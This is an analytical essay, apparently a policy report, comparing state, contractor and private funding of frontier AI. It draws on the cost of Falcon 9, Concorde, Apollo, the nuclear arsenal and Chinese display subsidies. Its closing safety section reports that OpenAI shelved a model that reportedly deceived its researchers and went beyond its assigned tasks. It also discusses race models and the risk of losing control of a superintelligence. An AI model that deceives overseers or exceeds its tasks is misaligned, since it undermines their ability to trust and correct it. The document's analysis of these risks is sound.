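The cost of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket is the best-known evidence that government methods are expensive. In 2010 and 2011, NASA used a cost model to estimate what it would have spent developing the same rocket by its usual methods. Under NASA's usual cost-plus contracts, the government pays the contractor's expenses plus a fee. Under a fixed-price contract, the contractor covers any overrun. The estimates below, in 2010 dollars, come from NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011).

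| Estimate | Cost |
|---|---|
| First estimate, traditional NASA approach | $3,977 million |
| First estimate, more commercial approach | $1,695 million |
| Revised estimate, cost-plus contract | $1,383 million |
| Revised estimate, fixed-price contract | $443 million |
| SpaceX's actual cost, including the smaller Falcon 1 | about $390 million |

NASA's revised figures differ by a factor of three. People often quote the first and last rows instead, which suggest that NASA would have spent ten times as much. NASA revised its estimate after staff visited SpaceX and found, among other things, that the company was reusing more existing hardware than the first estimate had assumed.

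Even that overstates the difference in the cost of the rocket itself. Half the gap is $483 million for the contractor's fee, program support and unexpected problems, which only the cost-plus figure includes. For the rocket's two stages alone, the cost-plus estimate is about twice the fixed-price one.

NASA verified SpaceX's costs but found it hard to determine why they were so low. SpaceX credited a small workforce, fewer layers of management and doing most of the work itself, since a dollar paid to a subcontractor really cost it $3 to $5. In NASA's model, the gap comes first from government oversight and then from changing requirements, but the analysts chose these settings, so the model can't confirm that they caused it. The model's database contained no commercial projects at the time, according to another NASA presentation.

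A similar penalty would do less harm to an AI program, because most of the budget goes to hardware that everyone buys from the same few suppliers. In a $30 billion project with 80 percent of the money in hardware, doubling the cost of everything else would leave $18 billion for hardware instead of $24 billion. The project would lose a quarter of its compute, a much smaller setback than falling six months behind in its methods.

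Falcon 9's success was also not purely private, because NASA paid a few hundred million dollars toward the rocket's development, as Zapata points out in *The Opportunity in Commercial Approaches for Future NASA Deep Space Exploration Elements*. The comparison is therefore between two ways for a government to pay a company.

### Researchers, clearances, sites and users

A state lab would have trouble hiring researchers, even though their pay would be a small part of its costs. Meta reportedly offered some AI researchers more than $100 million in 2025, while the president of the United States earns $400,000 a year. Paying 300 researchers $5 million each would cost $1.5 billion a year, or 5 percent of the price of a $30 billion cluster. A government could afford that, but it would have to exempt the researchers from its pay rules and defend the salaries to voters.

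Security clearances would narrow the choice of recruits further, because applicants normally must be US citizens. The think tank MacroPolo found that only 37 percent of the top AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in the United States. Some of the others have since become citizens, but a project that excluded the rest would lose people whom private labs could keep. Clearances would also delay hiring. In 2025 a top-secret clearance took about eight months on average, during which training methods would improve nearly fivefold at a rate of tenfold a year.

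Politicians also like to spread money widely. The first 278 research projects of the Genesis Mission went to teams covering all 50 states, according to TechNews' *美國能源部 Genesis Mission 首批獲選 278 項計畫出爐，AI 加速能源與國安科研突破* (2026). The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) reports that the total reached 297 by October. Spreading grants this way is reasonable for science and gives many members of Congress a reason to protect the program. But if legislators divided a frontier training cluster among their home states, they could lower its utilization while still citing the full number of chips.

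A secret lab would also have few users. Private labs learn where their models fail from millions of users and turn those failures into new training tasks. Intelligence analysts could give expert feedback on their own tasks, which might be enough for a specialized model but not for a general one. Private labs' customers also pay for chips that would otherwise sit idle between training runs. A state cluster without customers has to find other work for its chips, or they will sit unused like those in the idle Chinese computing centers.

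### A ten-year bet on the wrong method

Japan's Fifth Generation project illustrates the risk of a state choosing a method too early. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched it in 1982 to build computers that could reason, translate and understand speech. The ministry set up a central institute in Tokyo, and eight electronics companies lent researchers to the institute. The plan was to write human knowledge as logical rules and run them on special machines with many processors working in parallel.

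The project spent more than $400 million over ten years and produced working parallel machines and software. But ordinary computers improved so quickly that few customers had reason to buy specialized ones, and rules written by hand worked badly for messy tasks such as speech. In 1992 the ministry offered the software to anyone for free. In terms of the formula, the project had money and decent hardware, but its methods were poorly suited to its goals.

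Private start-ups in the United States made the same bet in the 1980s, selling special computers for rule-based AI, and most of them failed when the market collapsed around 1987. Customers forced the companies to stop, while the Japanese project largely kept to its ten-year plan. A state that kept scaling AI after investors had left would run a similar risk.

### What a state could do better

A government's largest advantage is that it can combine chips that now belong to rivals. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling would give the largest American project four to five times as much compute. With four times as much and the same losses as in the first example, the project would have 4 × ½ × ⅓, or two thirds, of the effective compute of the leading lab before the merger. If the labs' researchers also joined and brought their methods, it would have twice as much as that lab. If it also avoided the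 loss in utilization, it would have four times as much, a lead of about seven months at growth of tenfold a year.

So a merger of the labs could beat any single lab, while a new state institute with the same chips probably could not. The merged project could also combine the labs' secrets. If one lab has better data and another wastes less compute in later training, a model that used both advantages might be better than either lab's own, though such gains don't always add up.

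Legal priority would help a state-directed program get chips, power equipment and construction crews sooner. The Manhattan Project had an extreme form of this advantage. When copper was scarce, the Treasury lent it more than 13,000 tons of silver for the electromagnets that separated uranium, a loan no private company could have obtained.

Companies did most of the work on the Manhattan Project, which people often cite as proof that a state can do better than industry. DuPont designed, built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Tennessee Eastman and Union Carbide ran the main uranium plants at Oak Ridge. The University of California managed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, which took only about 4 percent of the project's money. The Army chose the goals and sites, paid the bills and enforced secrecy. It relied on contractors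 because they already knew how to build and run huge chemical plants.

The Manhattan Project also does little to support the idea that a state should save money by avoiding duplication. Nobody knew in 1942 which way of making bomb material would work, so the Army paid for three ways of enriching uranium and for plutonium production. In AI, several labs probably run many of the same failed experiments, and a merged project could run each of them once. But if one director chose all the experiments, a mistake like Japan's would affect the whole country's program.

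### The argument over public AI

Sitaraman and Pascal make the fullest argument for a state lab in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a 2024 Vanderbilt University paper. They want the US government to own and run data centers, train its own models and hire its own experts, while regulating private AI companies like public utilities. They consider existing programs too small and too dependent on private suppliers.

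Sitaraman and Pascal are mainly concerned with independence. A government that relies on one or two companies can face high prices, or an owner who withholds a service because of a political disagreement. They cite Elon Musk's control over the Starlink satellite service in Ukraine. They also argue that a public lab would work on unprofitable problems and would not have to earn profits for shareholders. Its staff would also make the government a better customer, because they could judge contractors' offers.

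Glenn Lockwood, who worked in government supercomputing before moving to the AI industry, responds to such proposals in *A critique of the call for public AI*. He considers staffing the biggest obstacle and calls the idea of cheaper, "mission-driven" AI experts absurd. He argues that government labs move slowly because they work by consensus, and that talented people don't want to work in a bureaucracy that can't remove poor performers. He would like to see a top government supercomputer train a trillion-parameter model to completion, instead of running it for a few steps and publishing a paper.

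He also asks what would happen to a public cluster when Congress fails to pass a budget. The loss would be limited. The record government shutdown of 2025 lasted 43 days, so a cluster that sat idle throughout would lose 12 percent of a year's compute. Contractors can also keep a lab running for a while, as Lockwood's employer did when it kept paying him during a budget lapse.

Lockwood is more convincing about whether a state lab could reach the frontier, and Sitaraman and Pascal about why a government should not depend entirely on its suppliers. The two positions are partly compatible, because a public lab a year behind the frontier could still test private models, handle secret data and give the government an alternative for routine work.

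A government that owns its data centers would save less by avoiding private profit than Sitaraman and Pascal suggest. It doesn't pay a cloud company's profit, but it still pays the chipmaker's, which is probably larger. For example, Los Alamos's next two supercomputers will come from Hewlett Packard Enterprise and use Nvidia chips, according to the US nuclear weapons agency (NNSA, 2026).

Lockwood's preferred model already exists at Oak Ridge, where the government owns the laboratory and a contractor, UT-Battelle, runs it. The contractor can set salaries more freely than a federal agency, and companies build the lab's computers.

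### State lab, contractor or customer

A government that decided to pay for frontier training could therefore build its own lab, fund one contractor or buy from several competing labs.

| | State lab | State-funded contractor | Purchase from competing labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs the researchers | The government | One company, university or joint venture | Several companies |
| Main advantage | Control and secrecy | One large cluster and an experienced team | Current methods, users and a choice of suppliers |
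| Main loss | Pay, hiring and outdated methods | Overhead and dependence on one supplier | Money divided among several clusters |
| Precedent | Bletchley Park | Manhattan Project | NASA's cargo and crew flights |

State labs can work under the right conditions. Post Office engineers built one of the first electronic computers in less than a year for Bletchley Park, Britain's state-run wartime codebreaking center. But the war gave the government its pick of the country's mathematicians, who had no better-paid offers.

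A government that funds one contractor instead of several competing labs gets a larger project but risks choosing the wrong lab. Suppose three private labs each have one unit of effective compute, and the government pays for three more. If it gives everything to one lab, that lab has four units. If it divides the money equally, each has two. Funding one lab therefore doubles the best lab's effective compute, which is equivalent to 3.6 months of growth at a rate of tenfold a year. This is the better choice only if the government is confident that the chosen lab's own mistakes won't set it back by more than that.

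NASA's experience supports paying for more than one supplier. In 2014 it awarded Boeing up to $4.2 billion and SpaceX up to $2.6 billion to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. SpaceX, the cheaper and less experienced supplier, first carried astronauts there in 2020. Boeing's first flight with a crew, in 2024, had so many faults that NASA brought the capsule home empty. If NASA had chosen only Boeing, it would have had to keep buying seats from Russia.

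This design has a serious weakness for a state that wants to continue after private investors leave. NASA expected its suppliers to contribute their own money, and in 2007 it ended its agreement with Rocketplane Kistler, the other company it had first chosen for cargo flights, because the company couldn't raise enough private financing. AI labs could have the same problem after a crash. The government would then have to pay the full cost, much of it in advance. A fixed price would no longer protect it from overruns, because a bankrupt supplier can't cover them.

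A crash would also remove some of the state's disadvantages. Researchers would have fewer rival offers, and private labs would improve their methods more slowly, so a state program could keep up more easily. Lockwood argues that the US government has been a great innovator in technologies with no commercial interest, such as nuclear weapons and the moon landing, but that AI is different because it makes money. If AI stopped making money, that objection to a state program would be much weaker.

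## State-funded technology races that outlasted commercial logic

Governments have funded some technologies for decades with no prospect of a profit, and have abandoned others partway through construction. The table compares six programs. Not every program has a published peak-year total, so the cost column gives the nearest available figure, not adjusted for inflation unless noted.

| Program | Motive | Peak yearly cost, or nearest figure | Years of funding | Who could end it | What stopped its growth |
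|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear arsenal | Deter the Soviet Union | $98 billion on average (1996 dollars) | 1940 to today | President and Congress | A surplus, then the end of the Cold War |
| Apollo | Beat the Soviet Union to the moon | $5.2 billion for all of NASA (1965) | 1961–1973 | President and Congress | A budget squeeze, then victory |
| Concorde, British share | Overtake American aircraft makers | At least £82 million (1972) | 1962–1984, mostly before 1980 | Britain and France, jointly | A lack of buyers |
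| US supersonic airliner | Match Concorde | About $290 million requested (fiscal 1971) | 1963–1971 | Congress | A vote |
| Superconducting Super Collider | Lead in particle physics | $640 million requested (fiscal 1994) | 1987–1993 | Congress | A budget squeeze and a vote |
| Chinese displays | Replace imports, build local industry | 3.8 billion yuan for one company (2023) | 2000s to today | Many local governments, and Beijing | Nothing so far |

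### An arsenal with no agreed size

*The Hidden Costs of Our Nuclear Arsenal* (Schwartz, 1998) estimates that the United States spent almost $5.5 trillion on nuclear weapons between 1940 and 1996, in 1996 dollars. That averages $98 billion a year, or roughly $200 billion in today's money. Nobody knows which year was the most expensive, because the government never added up the costs.

The US nuclear buildup began with a visible rival. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and the Korean War started the next year. In 1953 the US government committed almost as much money to making bomb materials as the whole Manhattan Project had cost. Officials also exaggerated Soviet activity. Air Force intelligence wrongly assumed that the Soviets would build thousands of long-range bombers because the Air Force itself was doing so.

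The US nuclear arsenal grew far beyond what senior officers thought necessary, and fear of the Soviet Union doesn't explain the excess. In 1957 Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, estimated that 720 warheads on submarines would deter a Soviet attack. The United States already had six times that many warheads, and it built 7,178 more in 1960 alone.

Schwartz gives several reasons why the US military ordered too many nuclear warheads. The most instructive is that the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, paid for them, so the Army, Navy and Air Force could order them for free. The services also competed for missions and prestige, and towns near the weapons plants came to depend on the work. A military that ordered AI training runs on another agency's budget would have the same reason to order too many.

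Nobody could say when the U.S. nuclear arsenal was large enough. In 1974 the defense secretary asked for the ability to destroy 70 percent of the industry that the Soviet Union would need to recover from a nuclear war. His staff took this to mean 70 percent of every factory. The mistake created a demand for perhaps several thousand extra weapons, and officials discovered the mistake only years later.

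Growth eventually stopped. The government ended production of highly enriched uranium for weapons in 1964 because it had far more than it needed. After the Soviet Union collapsed, yearly spending on nuclear weapons fell to about $35 billion by 1998, 39 percent below the 1990 level. But the program outlasted the Soviet Union, and in more than fifty years Congress had terminated nuclear weapons projects only a handful of times.

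### Apollo's budget fell before the landing

NASA's annual budget rose from $500 million in 1960 to $5.2 billion in 1965, according to *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, which attributes the increase to a perceived Soviet threat. Actual spending peaked in 1966, when NASA took about 4.4 percent of the federal budget, according to CBS News' *Apollo 11*. By the first moon landing in July 1969, Congress was giving NASA about $4 billion a year.

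Some of this decline was normal. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* notes that spending on a development project usually peaks before its main activity, because engineers have to build the rockets before anyone can fly them. The falling budget therefore does not by itself prove that politicians had lost interest by 1966.

In 1968, with the Vietnam War and new social programs competing for money, NASA decided to stop making the Saturn V moon rocket after the fifteenth. In 1970 it canceled three planned landings. The budget squeeze stopped whatever might have followed Apollo, and winning the race to the Moon removed the argument for continuing Apollo itself. In its 1973 budget proposal, NASA stated that Apollo had met its objectives and that "FY 1974 funding is not required".

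Comparing Apollo with Artemis, NASA's current program to return to the moon, suggests how much the rivalry with the Soviet Union mattered to Apollo's funding. In *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, Dreier (2026) puts the cost of Apollo through the first landing at about $290 billion in 2025 dollars, and projects roughly $105 billion for Artemis, counting from 2017. He writes that the United States funded Apollo "like a race it had to win".

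### Two supersonic airliners

In 1962 Britain and France agreed to build Concorde, an airliner that would fly at twice the speed of sound. The next year President Kennedy committed the United States to a competing design. Officials on both sides of the Atlantic doubted that such planes would make money. Britain and France finished theirs and the United States didn't, so comparing the two projects is close to a controlled experiment.

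Kelsey (2023), in *When Missions Fail*, uses British government archives to show that the Treasury expected from the beginning that Concorde would lose money. The idea came from the state's own aeronautical engineers, and the aviation industry had doubts too. The Labour government that took office in 1964 sent a minister to Paris to withdraw Britain from the project. France cut off diplomatic communication, according to *Concorde’s first British test flight, 50 years on* (2019), and Britain gave in.

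The agreement was an international treaty, not a commercial contract. The historical article *A Treaty too Far?* explains that Britain risked heavy penalties if it withdrew, so officials argued that canceling would probably cost more than continuing. A minister confirmed in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, that the treaty didn't specify what Britain would owe if it canceled alone. In 1969 the attorney general put the chance of "unacceptable costs" at fifty-fifty.

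By 1970 officials in the responsible ministry were telling their minister that Concorde was "not an economic project" and that canceling it would save around £150 million. Kelsey found that the minister left most of this out of his paper for the cabinet. Tony Benn, a minister whose Bristol constituents built the plane, recalled in FlightGlobal that he saved it after 1974 by telling the cabinet that a quarter of a million jobs were at stake. Kelsey estimates that about 24,000 people in Britain had been working on it a few years earlier.

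Concorde was also easy to keep funding because its yearly cost, adjusted for inflation, stopped growing. Hansard (1973) lists British spending of £49 million in 1967 and £82 million in 1972, but at 1962 prices those figures were £37.5 million and £38 million. A minister who wanted to avoid a quarrel with France and with Bristol could therefore continue the project each year with almost no increase in real spending.

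In 1973 the manufacturers asked for £150 million to develop a quieter Concorde with a longer range, and proposed to build 100 aircraft by 1982. Officials didn't believe it would sell, and the British government refused to pay. Kelsey calls the resulting minimum program a masked cancellation. Production ended in 1979 after 16 aircraft (Hansard, 1980). Planners in the mid-1960s had assumed 150. By the end of 1980 Concorde had cost the British public £849 million, after receipts (Hansard, 1981).

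The US government spent nearly $1 billion on a supersonic airliner under three presidents before Congress cancelled it in 1971, according to *The Supersonic Transport* (2019). Supporters argued that cancelling it would waste the money already spent, and that 26 airlines had ordered 122 of the planes. HistoryNet reports that the Senate mostly debated whether the plane made economic sense, and that most senators decided it didn't. Congress ended the program even though Concorde and a Soviet supersonic airliner had already flown and thousands of Boeing workers stood to lose their jobs.

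Congress had no treaty to break, and could end the project by refusing the next year's money. Kelsey also suggests that the United States, having just landed on the moon, could bear to give up a race, while Britain clung to one of the few fields in which it led. Both probably contributed. But Britain had been equally proud of the TSR-2, an advanced military jet, and canceled it in 1965 to save money. FlightGlobal notes that historians still debate whether the government sacrificed the TSR-2 because it couldn't get out of Concorde.

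Concorde may also have prevented a better airliner from being built. In 1970 the cabinet dropped the BAC 3-11, a conventional wide-body jet, partly because Britain couldn't afford both aircraft, although ministers accepted that the 3-11 would have been good for the industry.

### Two billion dollars of tunnel

The Superconducting Super Collider was to be the world's largest particle accelerator, built in an 87-kilometer underground ring in Texas. Its estimated cost rose from $5.3 billion in 1987 to $8.25 billion in 1991, according to *Superconducting Super Collider Cost and Schedule* (1993), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO. By 1993 the estimate was approaching $11 billion. The auditors expected the project to bring no direct benefit to national security.

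On October 19, 1993, the House voted 282 to 143 to end the Superconducting Super Collider (AIP, *House Vote on Termination of the SSC*, 1993). The House had now rejected the project three times in 16 months. About a fifth of the machine had been built, at a cost of $2 billion. The $640 million that the Clinton administration had requested to continue construction went toward shutting the project down instead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Pulls the Plug on Super Collider* (1993).

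*Looking Back* (1993), a contemporary analysis from the American Institute of Physics, lists rising costs, pressure to cut the deficit, poor bookkeeping and the lack of foreign money among the causes. Opponents mostly conceded that the science was good. According to the analysis, Congress kept funding the space station, which had many of the same problems, because it supported more jobs in more places. Even so, the station had survived in the House by a single vote that June.

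The Super Collider had a friendly rival, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) that European countries were planning near Geneva. Losing the race mattered less because American physicists could still use the winning machine. They obtained a larger role in the LHC after the cancellation, according to APS's *October 1993*, and shared in the discovery of the Higgs boson there.

### Displays: losses that bought a market

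A modern flat-panel display factory costs $5 billion to $9 billion. Chinese governments typically cover 50 to 70 percent of the investment through share purchases, cash, and cheap loans and land, according to ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in the Display Industry?* (2024). ITIF, a Washington think tank that wants a firmer American response to Chinese subsidies, estimates that BOE, the largest Chinese manufacturer, received $3.9 billion in subsidies from 2010 to 2021.

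BOE lost 490 million yuan in the first quarter of 2012 but still made a small profit for the year, according to Marbridge Consulting's *BOE Hefei and Ordos Plants to Begin Production by Year-End* (2013). Such profits don't show how much public money BOE received. The city of Fuzhou lent it 6.3 billion yuan to build a factory and later forgave the loan, as Digitimes' *BOE exempt from repaying CNY6.3 billion government loans* reports.

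A local government fund in Hefei owned most of a new factory, while BOE held 8.33 percent. The factory lost 2.7 billion yuan in nine months. Yicai Global's *China’s BOE to Spend Almost USD1 Billion to Hike Stake in Hefei* explains that the state gradually sells its share back once a factory is running smoothly. Local taxpayers therefore bear most of the losses in the worst years.

No single vote could have ended China's public funding of display factories, because if one city stopped funding them, others were competing for the next one. Information Display's *China Continues to Expand Display Operations* describes local governments that treated new factories as a remedy for an economic downturn. According to Rhodium Group's *Far From Normal*, many Chinese companies also expect the state to support them, so lenders worry less about whether a project will be profitable.

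China's share of the world's production of liquid crystal displays rose from nothing in 2004 to 72 percent in 2024. Japanese companies stopped investing in the largest factories around 2010, partly because prices had fallen so far. China's losses did produce a dominant industry, but the state kept subsidizing it. In 2023 the display maker BOE received 3.8 billion yuan in subsidies, more than its profit of 2.5 billion.

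### Which causes hold up

A cause that explains why states keep paying should be present in the programs that lasted and absent from the ones that didn't.

| Program | Visible rival | Military use | Costly to break | Industry that needs the money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arsenal | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Still funded |
| Apollo | Yes | Slight | No | Yes | Ended after its goal |
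| Concorde | Yes | Slight | Yes | Yes | Finished on a small scale |
| US supersonic airliner | Yes | Slight | No | Yes | Canceled |
| Super Collider | Friendly | No | No | Mostly in Texas | Canceled |
| Chinese displays | Yes | Some | Yes, for cities that own factories | Yes | Still funded and growing |

The US airliner program ended despite having a visible rival and a large industry behind it, so those two factors are not enough to keep a program going. The programs that lasted also had either a clear military use or a commitment that was expensive to break. Displays have some military value, for example in fighter cockpits, but a city that had already put billions into a factory had a more immediate reason to keep it open.

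Britain canceled the TSR-2 even though its air force needed such a plane, because the government expected to buy American F-111s instead. Military need protects a domestic program best when the state can't buy a substitute. Britain could similarly decide to rely on American AI models, while China could not count on being able to buy them.

Budget squeezes often end programs, but mostly those that are cheap to cancel. Britain kept paying for Concorde even after it had to devalue its currency in 1967. The power to cancel a program by a single vote also explains little unless legislators already have a reason to cut. Congress had that power over the nuclear arsenal and hardly ever used it.

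For AI, this suggests that the form of a funding commitment could matter as much as its size. If a national AI project rented its chips and needed a new appropriation every year, Congress could stop it about as easily as it stopped the Super Collider. A treaty with allies to build shared data centers would be much harder to leave, and could keep the project funded long after officials had stopped believing in it.

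These patterns fit all six cases, but that is weak confirmation. With only six programs and several possible causes, other explanations would fit too.

### Sustaining a technology and scaling it

A technology can stay in use for decades without anyone building a larger version. British Airways and Air France flew Concordes from 1976 until 2003, and the British fleet became profitable in 1982, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASP’s Cost to Soar Beyond SST*, but no larger or faster successor followed. NASA kept sending astronauts into space after Apollo, but for half a century no rocket carried as much into orbit as the Saturn V.

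Merely maintaining a nuclear arsenal can be very expensive. CBO's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2023 to 2032* notes that for several decades the United States extended the life of its existing weapons instead of fielding new ones. CBO's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (2025) estimates that current plans will cost about $95 billion a year. Much of that will go toward replacing old missiles, submarines and bombers. The military stockpile is about 3,700 warheads, down from more than 30,000 in the 1960s.

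A government that took over from private AI investors could easily end up in the same position. It might spend $100 billion a year to run existing models, replace worn-out chips and train one new model a year at about the same cost as the last. With chips improving by 30 percent a year, a flat training budget would take more than five years to buy four times as much compute, an increase that frontier developers have recently achieved in about one year. Better training methods would still make the models more capable, but compute would no longer grow rapidly.

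Of the six programs, only the nuclear arsenal in the 1950s and Chinese displays kept scaling for a decade or more. Warheads accounted for only about 7 percent of total nuclear spending, so the government could build thousands more without a proportional increase in the budget. Display factories got bigger because the market for televisions and phones was growing.

### How AI differs

The main difference is that the costs of AI rise faster. NASA's budget grew about tenfold between 1960 and 1965 and then stopped growing. The cost of a cluster for one frontier run would grow almost as much in two of the steps described earlier, from $30 billion to $280 billion. Two more generations of frontier models could therefore require a proportional increase close to the one that the United States was willing to fund once, in a race against the Soviet Union.

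The cost of frontier AI clusters triples at each step, and Concorde would not have survived such growth. If British spending on the aircraft had tripled every year from 1967, it would have reached about £9 billion by 1972 at 1962 prices, more than a fifth of the British economy. The cost of display factories has risen slowly. BOE agreed in 2012 to build a $5.3 billion factory in Chongqing, and the one it confirmed for Chengdu ten years later was to cost $8.8 billion.

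AI also has hundreds of millions of paying and nonpaying users, while the US government was the only customer for its warheads and moon rockets. That makes Chinese displays the closest of the six cases to AI. BOE's subsidies in 2023 equaled about 2 percent of its revenue, although that figure excludes earlier help with building its factories. If customers pay for most of a frontier model, the state has to cover only the rest.

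But customers also make failure more visible. Warheads had no market price, so nobody could use one to prove that the 20,000th was worthless. If an AI company's revenue collapses, opponents of public funding can cite the figures, as opponents of the American supersonic airliner did.

Disagreement about what counts as AGI could prolong state funding or cut it short. Apollo had a clear point of success, but deterrence had no endpoint, and spending on it never stopped. With AGI, officials could keep asking for another training run, and no one could prove that the race was over. A president who needed to save money could use the same ambiguity to declare that the country had already won.

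### A biased sample

People remember these programs because they were spectacular, which makes them a poor guide to how often states keep paying. Kelsey warns in particular against generalizing from the postwar United States, which accounted for 69 percent of the world's research and development spending in 1960, a lead no country has now.

His less famous example is the Advanced Gas-Cooled Reactor, a British design for nuclear power plants. The state agency behind it resembled NASA, with generous funding, freedom to experiment and an inspiring goal, but no foreign country bought one of the reactors. One economist estimated that the reactors and Concorde together lost about £33 billion in 2023 prices. A history of state technology that includes Apollo but omits the reactors will make persisting with such projects look wiser than it was.

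The example of Chinese displays has the same problem. BOE attracts attention because it won. In early 2012, an outsider would have seen a company that was losing money and depended on local officials. A fair test would include the subsidized companies that failed, in displays and other industries, but many of them left few public records.

This evidence excludes technologies that never became state programs, which is its largest gap. Investors regularly give up on expensive technologies, and usually no government takes over. The six programs can therefore show how state funding lasts or ends, but not how likely a government is to start paying when private investors leave.

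## What state and ideological funding would mean for AI safety

If governments or founders took over funding from investors, different people would decide how carefully to build the next model, and they would answer to different critics. A contract dispute at the Pentagon and OpenAI's decision not to release a model, both in 2026, give some idea of what would change.

### How each funder affects caution

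A company that sells AI has to release it. Customers then find faults, outside researchers can test the model, and people it harms can sue. But the company loses sales every week it waits, so it has a reason to release a model too early.

OpenAI resisted that pressure in September 2026, when it dropped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

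Commercial interest probably favored caution here. The main improvement in GPT-6.1 Astra was supposed to be its ability to work without human help, and few companies would let an AI that deceives people work unsupervised. OpenAI could also keep selling GPT-6 Astra, which it had launched earlier that month. A lab running out of money with nothing else to sell would have found it much harder to wait.

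A government lab that trains a model for its own use has no public launch to cancel if the model fails a safety test. Its managers would decide in private whether officials could use the model, and outsiders might never learn about the failure. However, the lab wouldn't have to release a dangerous model to pay its bills. It could also guard the model better than most companies do, and one official could stop the whole program.

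The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a warning about relying on a government official for AI safety. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the court's opinion. In February 2026 Pentagon head Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused, and in March Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk and the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days.

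On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the exclusion. A judge in San Francisco had found a separate designation unlawful in August, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

Anthropic could afford to refuse because its Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, roughly 2 percent of its annual revenue at the late-2025 rate. If the Pentagon had been covering the $30 billion gap in the earlier example of a $50 billion training run, refusing would have meant giving up the run. Supporters of the Pentagon can argue that an elected government should decide how its military uses AI. But if the company can't set limits, only the law can, and Congress has passed few laws on AI.

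Founders who pay for a lab themselves have no investors or legislature to satisfy, and may not need customers either. They could delay a model for years if it worried them, or rush it if they were afraid of losing to a competitor. Safety would then depend heavily on one person's judgment, and founders disagree about how fast to build. Amodei has called for a slowdown, while Zuckerberg considers it riskier to build too slowly. Founders still have to obey the law, but liability usually matters only after a product has harmed someone.

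### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects safety when several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

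A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins when e = 0, and it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose there are n teams and nobody knows how skilled any of them is. If one team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases the cut only adds risk. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

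s × e ÷ µ = 1 ÷ n, so s = µ ÷ (e × n)

If the result is above 1, the team chooses complete safety. Teams therefore take more risk when there are many of them, when they are hostile to each other, and when skill matters little compared with cutting corners (a low µ). The table shows the chance of disaster with µ = 2, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
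|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Letting teams know where they stand against their rivals adds risk, because a team that knows it is weak cuts corners on safety to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind does the same to stay ahead. However, if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, adding teams makes a disaster less likely, because a weak team then rarely wins.

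Five mildly hostile private labs that publish their test scores would have a 45 percent chance of disaster. If two governments replaced them, and each considered the other's victory as bad as a disaster, the chance would be 33 percent if they kept their progress secret and 42 percent if spies revealed all of it to the other side. Fewer competitors reduce the risk, but greater hostility can cancel most of the benefit. The values of µ and e are invented, so only the comparison between these cases is meaningful.

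The model doesn't include money, but one can treat funding as an increase in a team's skill. When all teams know each other's skill, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e. If e is 1 and the lead is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 50 percent. Funding that adds 0.3 to the leader's skill raises that level to 80 percent, while the same funding for the second team lowers it to 20 percent. State money is therefore most dangerous when it goes to a team slightly behind the leader, and a government whose team is in that position has an obvious reason to spend.

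The model also assumes that any team can be completely safe if it accepts the delay. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a very capable AI is safe, so a slow project without rivals could still fail. The model further assumes that safety never helps a team win. Commenters in *ai arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggest that an AI may need some safety to be useful, as OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra implies. They also propose adding a regulator to the model. Because the modeled race happens only once, teams can't learn from the faults of earlier AI systems.

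### Would a national project defeat its own purpose?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from two premises that supporters of a national superintelligence project already accept: superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and governments are rational and know this. It argues that anyone who accepts both premises should oppose a race.

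If superintelligence could disable China's nuclear deterrent, China would have a reason to attack American data centers before the project was finished. China might not attack if it hadn't noticed the danger, but then there would be no need to race. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but such large data centers are hard to hide. China might also hold off if it expected to win, but then the race would be too close for either side to pause for safety.

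Even without a war, the United States might lose control of the AI. A decisive advantage requires progress so fast that rivals can't catch up, and progress that fast leaves little time for testing. If the government did keep control, the few people in charge of an AI that could defeat any foreign army could also use it to overpower the rest of the American state.

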